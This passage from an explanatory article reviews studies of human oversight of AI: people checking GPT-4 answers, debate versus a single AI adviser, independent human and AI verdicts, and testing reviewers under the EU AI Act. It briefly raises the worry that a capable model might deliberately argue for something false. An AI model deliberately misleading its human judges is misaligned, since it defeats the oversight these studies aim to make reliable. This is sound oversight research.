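The research questions did not help overall. In the first wave of participants, they lowered accuracy slightly, from 74% to 72%. This effect disappeared in the second wave, which was smaller and received a $15 bonus for most right answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert.

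After researching GPT-4's answers, participants were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research gave them some useful information, but it usually failed to expose the mistake. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people become more confident in a conclusion whenever they find support for any part of the argument. Alternatively, the questions may have been misleading, and online sources may have pointed people towards the same mistakes the model made. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because nobody researched the answers after being told that they came from a less reliable source.

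Seeing the model's answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. In the small group without AI, two of the ten members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With 48 questions, luck alone would make people's scores vary by about 6 points if they answered independently and all questions were equally hard. Scores in the group that saw GPT-4's answers varied by only 4 points, as you would expect if most people ended up with the model's answer. However, the ten people without AI were not randomly assigned, so this possibility needs a proper test.

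Earlier results had been more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that people who answered factual questions correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that would stop working once the model could answer everything they could. But the message counts may also differ because harder questions led to longer conversations.

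### Debate and the single adviser

AI assistance can raise reviewers' accuracy by making flaws easier to see or by shifting their threshold for flagging them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two kinds of AI support can produce equal performance but lead people to make different kinds of error.

The most studied form of assistance is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In most of these experiments, researchers assign that model the wrong answer half the time.

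Research in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) later tested debaters and single advisers who could read a text hidden from the judge, and found that judges did better with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when the adviser was a person, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

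Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate also helps people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser. Each of the 896 sessions had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

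| Judges | Form of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The often-quoted gain of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the difference between their final scores with debate and with the adviser, and about half of it comes from the adviser lowering their accuracy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate's advantage over the adviser also did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the study does not establish that it is larger for mainstream judges.

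#### What changed in the judges

In the published results, judges rejected 37% of the single adviser's wrong positions and 16% of its right ones, for a d′ of 0.67 and a c of 0.66. These values are almost the same as in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, but accuracy was only 60%, compared with 71% in that experiment. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from how often the AI was wrong. If a quarter of this adviser's positions had been wrong instead of half, the same judges would have scored about 72%.

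Debate judges were right 70.1% of the time. If we treat a debate as a choice between two arguments, the forced-choice formula gives a d′ of 0.75, only slightly above 0.67. A judge with a d′ of 0.67 and no bias would be right 63% of the time after hearing one argument and 68% after comparing two. Most of debate's advantage could therefore come from hearing both sides and no longer leaning towards a lone adviser, rather than from the debaters' rebuttals. This calculation is rough because the judges also relied on what they already believed.

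A fairer test of the rebuttals would compare debate with two advisers who argue for opposite answers and never respond to each other. Recchia and colleagues note that this setup was the strongest alternative to debate in an earlier study by Arnesen and colleagues.

Debate improved confidence ratings more clearly. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 with the adviser. These values fit the single-outcome form of the score, in which saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Higher accuracy accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.104 difference, so most of it reflects better calibration, more informative confidence or both. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

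#### A newer and weaker result

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes five experiments in which a total of 507 people judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Each person judged only one claim, so what they learned from one debate could not affect their judgment in another.

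Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while the single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When people read a debate and then judged a different claim on the same subject, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was not significant. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but not that it turns non-experts into reliable judges. The percentages match 38 right answers among 92 people before the debate and 53 after. If those are the counts, the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes chance. The debate group also started 10 points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was only about 9 points higher than the adviser group's, with a standard error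 of nearly 8 points.

Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often, so their confidence had some metacognitive sensitivity. Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

#### Whether the comparison is fair

An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline to compare debate with, because anyone who trusts it will be right only half the time. Most AI models in real use give the answer they rate most likely, so a judge who deferred to one would often do well, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which debate or a similar method helped human judges do better than simply consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment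 doesn't fill this gap, because they also assigned their adviser's positions.

The argument for the usual comparison is that it gives equal weight to cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. A developer who worries that a capable model might deliberately argue for something false should care more about the cases where it is wrong than about average accuracy. Reporting hit rates and false-alarm rates separately would address both concerns, because readers could then calculate accuracy for whatever they expect the AI's error rate to be.

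### Combining independent verdicts

Another approach is to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has given her own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simple version. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's verdict decides.

Berger and colleagues simulated this method using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, which included skin cancer diagnoses, judgements of deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. They compared it with showing people the AI's advice before they made a final decision. Independent verdicts were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points.

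The method did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong:

| When the first person disagreed with the AI | AI's advice shown | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision rejects a wrong AI verdict | 80% | 47% |
| Final decision rejects a right AI verdict | 66% | 29% |

Berger and colleagues define a hit as following correct advice. If we instead treat a wrong AI verdict as the signal, the rates in the table give a d′ of 0.43 for people who saw the advice and 0.48 for the second person. The criterion c changes far more, from −0.63 to 0.31. These values are approximate because the rates pool ten datasets. People who had already made up their minds rejected most opposing advice, right or wrong, while the second person had no previous answer to defend. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from a better threshold rather than better detection of the AI's mistakes.

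This threshold suits tasks where the AI is usually right and both kinds of error are about equally harmful. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets. When it was wrong, independent verdicts were about 12 points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch rare but serious AI errors could be worse off with this method.

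This rule is equivalent to sending a first reviewer's flags to a second reviewer, because the AI's verdict is overturned only if both people reject it. In the example with 20 flaws in 1,000 outputs, that meant catching about 10 flaws instead of 14. The real number caught could be lower, because people and AI models often find the same cases difficult and make the same mistakes.

Even when the AI's advice was explained, independent verdicts were clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. The last three all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a second person's verdict was little better than chance. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people would have done better to follow it.

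The second person also costs money. The person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases across the datasets. A hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for those cases. The simulations suggest that a skilled second person adds several points of accuracy, but nobody in them knew they were settling a disagreement, and people might judge differently if they did.

### Testing reviewers under the EU's AI Act

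Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes effective oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. A reviewer who doesn't improve outcomes would not meet that description.

Regulators could check human oversight with a list of requirements or by testing reviewers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum write that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take a lot of resources and must cover many different settings. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has training, enough time and the power to stop the system, but not that she notices errors.

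A reviewer could be tested on known-answer items, but the test would be long if flaws are rare. If 2% of outputs are flawed, she has to review about 2,500 to see 50 flawed ones. A dedicated test with 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs is much shorter, but it measures a d′ of 1 with a standard error of about 0.26, and the high share of flaws may change her threshold. The tester could use the dedicated test to estimate d′ and hide a smaller number of flawed outputs in her ordinary work to measure how often she catches them there. Checking a sample of the outputs she rejects would show how much sound work she blocks.

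The d′ needed to justify human review depends on the use. A d′ of 1 may be enough when a missed flaw could kill someone, but not when a missed flaw would do about as much harm as a needless recheck. It is better to judge review by whether it reduces total harm compared with using the AI alone, counting harm from both missed flaws and wrongful rejections. Gaube and colleagues similarly include the risks that human intervention creates in their most demanding standard for oversight.

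The tests, like corrections to evaluation scores, would need repeating whenever the AI changes. Some flaws also need a different kind of test. A reviewer who sees one job application at a time may find nothing wrong with any single decision, even if the system treats one group worse overall. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose that people other than the reviewer monitor the system's decisions in bulk over days or weeks.

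Without such tests, the reviewer may take the blame for errors she had little chance of detecting. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes shift responsibility for a system's failures onto the person overseeing it. Measuring the reviewer's d′ would give her and the organisation evidence about whether she could have caught the error. The organisation could also find out, before anything went wrong, whether she was able to do the job.
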